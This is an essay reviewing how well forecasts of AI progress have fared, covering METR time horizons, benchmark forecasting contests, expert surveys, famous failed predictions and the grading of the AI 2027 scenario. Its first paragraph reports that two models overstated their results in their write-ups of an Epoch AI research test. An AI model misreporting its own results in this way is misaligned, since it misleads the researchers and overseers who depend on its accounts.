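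For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

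METR's November update included similar tests of judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they set narrow research tasks whose success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents had done all the engineering for the open-ended papers that reviewers rejected.

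AI could still speed up research greatly despite these failures. An assistant that writes the code and runs the experiments can double a team's pace without having good ideas of its own, as long as the team has enough ideas to test. But if progress remains limited by people's judgement, faster engineering will eventually bring little further gain. The tests of invention are therefore better evidence of how far AI can accelerate research than of whether it is doing so now.

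### One trajectory or several

Measurements suggest that AI progress consists of several trends, which can differ in level and rate of change. People who warn that others are ignoring "the trajectory" of AI usually have a single upward trend in mind.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

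Even two sets of programming tasks can give different time horizons for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the approach to a separate machine-learning benchmark and gets a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, which is close to METR's figures. But it puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, compared with METR's 12 hours, and that of GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes. A model's time horizon is therefore meaningful only if the tasks are named.

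The leading model also changes with the subject. Astra has a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 and scores a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. On Epoch's software engineering index, however, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra scores 164.

Rates of improvement have been more alike, at least for work that a program can check. Larger and better-trained base models tend to improve at many abilities together, and reinforcement learning adds most where software can mark the answers. This gives some support to the idea of a general trend. Naam thinks this trend breaks down outside the benchmarks, because the time horizon for real research inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend line predict. There is hardly any trend data on judgement yet, because METR's tests of it are new and estimating a rate of improvement requires results from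 several generations of models.

Forecasters therefore have to choose the measure that fits the risk they are forecasting. Software can check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, and an attacker can try many times, so the steep trend in METR's time horizons is a reasonable guide to hacking. For office automation, the share of freelance projects that AI completes and its error rate on easy questions are a better starting point. Anyone who predicts that AI will soon do all AI research has to explain how models that cannot yet design a useful test will learn to choose worthwhile research questions.

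## How earlier forecasts and dismissals turned out

Both sides of the dispute can point to failed predictions by the other. Sceptics cite Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who expected machines to do all human work by 1985, and Elon Musk, who has repeatedly promised self-driving cars within a year. Forecasters cite experts who thought AI would take decades to master mathematics that it mastered within a few years.

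Famous mistakes are a biased sample, because people repeat bold predictions that failed and forget dull ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls "the loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for the predictions the Ledger had settled, and much of the difference may come from how each chose its predictions. Forecasting contests are better evidence than either, because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all the participants.

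### Predictions that ran ahead of events

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Wrong by decades |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| Hinton, November 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so "people should stop training radiologists now" | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still train and employ them |
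| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | End of 2020 | There were none |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, by the Ledger's grading |

None of these forecasters said in advance who would judge the outcome or on what evidence. This hardly matters for Simon's forecast, because the machines of 1985 could do very little human work. Hinton's is harder to judge, because he made a claim about reading scans and drew a conclusion about a profession. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures, so a program could read scans better than any of them without being able to do the rest of the job. Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis.

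Predictions marked "missed" also differ greatly in how wrong they were. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The Ledger also marks as missed Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by late 2025, which was off by much less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many people's forecasts with eighteen months of results. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. What they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. An error of that size could ruin an investor with a loan to repay, but would make little difference to a government whose defences take three years to build.

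### Predictions that fell behind events

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. One question asked for the best score any AI would achieve by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The record was then 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, but the actual best score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely.

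Google released the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But other evidence suggests that they had underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which thought there was roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

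Steinhardt's contest does not show that AI always beats expectations. On a test of whether image-recognition programs could resist deliberate attempts to fool them, AI improved more slowly than the forecasters had predicted.

Some forecasters also improved with practice. Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and the true MATH score of 69.6% was close to the middle of his range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Soon afterwards GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with the help of a program that could run code. The contest's rules excluded calculators, so MATH scores from that summer need to be quoted with the rule that applied.

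A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

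| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four, because one general improvement in language models could produce all four results. Their figures would imply a chance of about three in 100,000 that all four would happen only if the results were independent, which they were not.

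The Olympiad result was also partly a matter of luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the AIs solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond any system. With one more hard problem on the exam, the same models might have missed gold, delaying the medal by a year.

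Experts were much further off on research mathematics. According to Todd, the median AI researcher in a large survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

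People have continued to underestimate AI progress, even over a few months. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that began on 20 April 2026, participants predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. From a starting figure of 1.5 hours, experts predicted a rise to 3.4 hours, superforecasters to 3.5 and the public to 3. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

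### A year that forecasters got mostly right

People who follow AI closely predicted benchmark results much more accurately in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

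| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
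| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model appeared around the time of the survey and raised some of the starting values. It scored 24% on FrontierMath, so respondents who knew about it had a smaller gain to predict than the table suggests. The FrontierMath and RE-Bench forecasts were very accurate, but respondents overestimated progress on SWE-Bench. The worst benchmark forecast was for hacking. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that some had ignored the existing trend because the test seemed hard.

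Forecasters who did well one year did not always do well the next. Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Dismissals and their reasons

In spring 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 and would "still not be imminent". The prediction is still open, but many of the reasons behind it can be checked now.

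| Reason given in 2025 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI scores badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy | No longer true: the best model scores above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Progress is slow and incremental | Contradicted by most measurements since |
| Most experts and superforecasters expect AGI in 50 or 100 years | Weaker, because both groups have underestimated AI since |
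| Models make major errors on simple questions | Partly true: the errors are rarer but still hard to predict |
| AI has had little clear effect on productivity | Still true of the economy as a whole, though not of every task |
| AGI needs fundamental discoveries that may take decades | Open |

In the discussion below the post, the writer said that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would not prove AGI had arrived, but that a high score would be a step towards it. The writer hoped somebody would achieve one within a few years, and somebody did in less than two. By the writer's own standard, that is evidence of progress towards AGI, so the prediction now rests mainly on the missing discoveries and the weak economic effects. Nobody will be able to settle the prediction in 2030 unless both sides have agreed what it means for AGI to be "imminent".

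Gary Marcus has a better record on dates than his opponents usually admit. In a newsletter on 1 January 2025, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would be much hyped but unreliable. He was right about AGI on most definitions, and the Ledger marks as missed Altman's opposite prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt forecast the kind of advance that came a year later, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

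Marcus's deeper objection is to faults he considers part of the technology. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports him telling an audience in December 2025 that language models "hallucinate anyway", whatever their instructions, and lack models of the world. These faults do still occur, but he set no deadline or permitted error rate, so no amount of improvement would count as a refutation. His bet with Miles Brundage avoids this problem because it names the tasks and ends in 2027.

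### What surveys of researchers measure

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would reach a high human level. The median answer was an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have since run the largest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They ask researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

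Half the respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The other half give its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. AI Impacts reports that the 2023 average, based on 1,714 responses, reached 50% in 2047. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

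Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation. In 2023 their answer was 2116, 69 years later than their answer for tasks. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The gap may arise because respondents first answer questions about particular occupations, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they picture a surgeon or a novelist instead of an abstract list of tasks. This seems likelier than the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that the question about jobs requires economic deployment as well as ability, because the instructions for both questions are to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 2023 date for occupations was also 48 years earlier than the 2022 one, which suggests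 that few respondents had a firm view.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and finds that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. A single "expert date" leaves out both this disagreement and the risk of early arrival. Aguilera Briones notes that the 2023 survey with a median of 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

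AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends "sooner than we thought", reports the results of the 2024 round. Its respondents gave earlier dates than in previous rounds but were still far too late on at least one question, the 2054 forecast for mathematics.

Question wording has caused trouble in newer panels too. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of them would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake. Someone who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, but only the second person thinks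 the panel might agree that progress was rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Grading a scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave a period-by-period scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because one year can be more likely than any other even when more than half the probability falls after it.

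*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the world has moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The overall estimate depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and counting all fifteen equally would have raised the estimate from 65% to 75%.

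By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about software repair. They acknowledged that the story was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects, and that their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

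In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect that during 2027 a company will probably have AI that could replace its human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. This conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is uncertain and covers only one company.

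Outsiders have graded the forecast similarly. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that in September 2025 the world was about a month behind the story. A reader replied that a month is a lot for a four-month-old prediction, because it means progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with AI 2027's authors but expected slower progress, moved its date for superhuman programmers only from 2032 to 2031. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists striking parallels between the story and real events, such as a model that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to program.

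Some of the other parallels are loose. In the story, officials remove people who sympathise with AI safety from an AI project. The actual event was that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how it could use the company's models, and a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch treats this as a partial match, but concedes that it cannot measure how many of the story's details were right. Readers of a long story have many chances to find details that resemble the news.

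Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees Kokotajlo's predictions as more accurate about technology than about politics. In his 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which did not happen. *AI 2027* has followed the same pattern so far, with good technical forecasts and a serious mistake about Chinese politics.

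Most of the grading covers the early part of the scenario, and the events that worry people are predicted for later. A pace of 75% is also meaningful only if progress is leading to the outcome the scenario predicts. If progress stalled just short of automated research, the scenario would have been nearly right for two years but wrong about all the later events that made it frightening.

### How far a good record carries over

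Over a year or two, extending the trend has generally predicted benchmark scores better than a feeling that a test is too hard. The hacking forecasts for 2025 are a clear example. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, on the 38 questions settled so far, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a formula that extended existing trends. But those questions also covered climate and weapons, and a formula that assumed no change did about as well as individual forecasters. Assuming no change would have predicted AI scores very badly, so its success must come from the other questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about forecasting AI than it seems.

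Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one, which turned out to be too low. In 2021, forecasters had almost no trend to extend on the MATH benchmark because hardly any models had been tested on it. People who predicted AI revenue for 2025 often followed the trend and expected it to keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold.

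Forecasts of social effects have been wrong in both directions. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected about half the revenue AI companies actually earned and three times the actual level of public concern. OpenAI raised its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters underestimated AI but were too optimistic about clean technology, so a general habit of expecting slow change cannot explain their mistakes.

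There is no track record for forecasts of catastrophe. The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for nearer-term events that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Accuracy on benchmarks cannot show which estimate is right, because both also depend on how AI systems will behave and how people will respond.

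In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and the experts gave 9%. The results of 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to raise a low estimate of risk that depended on AI staying weak for decades. They are much less informative for someone who expected rapid progress but trusted governments and companies to keep control. Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. In the spring 2026 survey they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.
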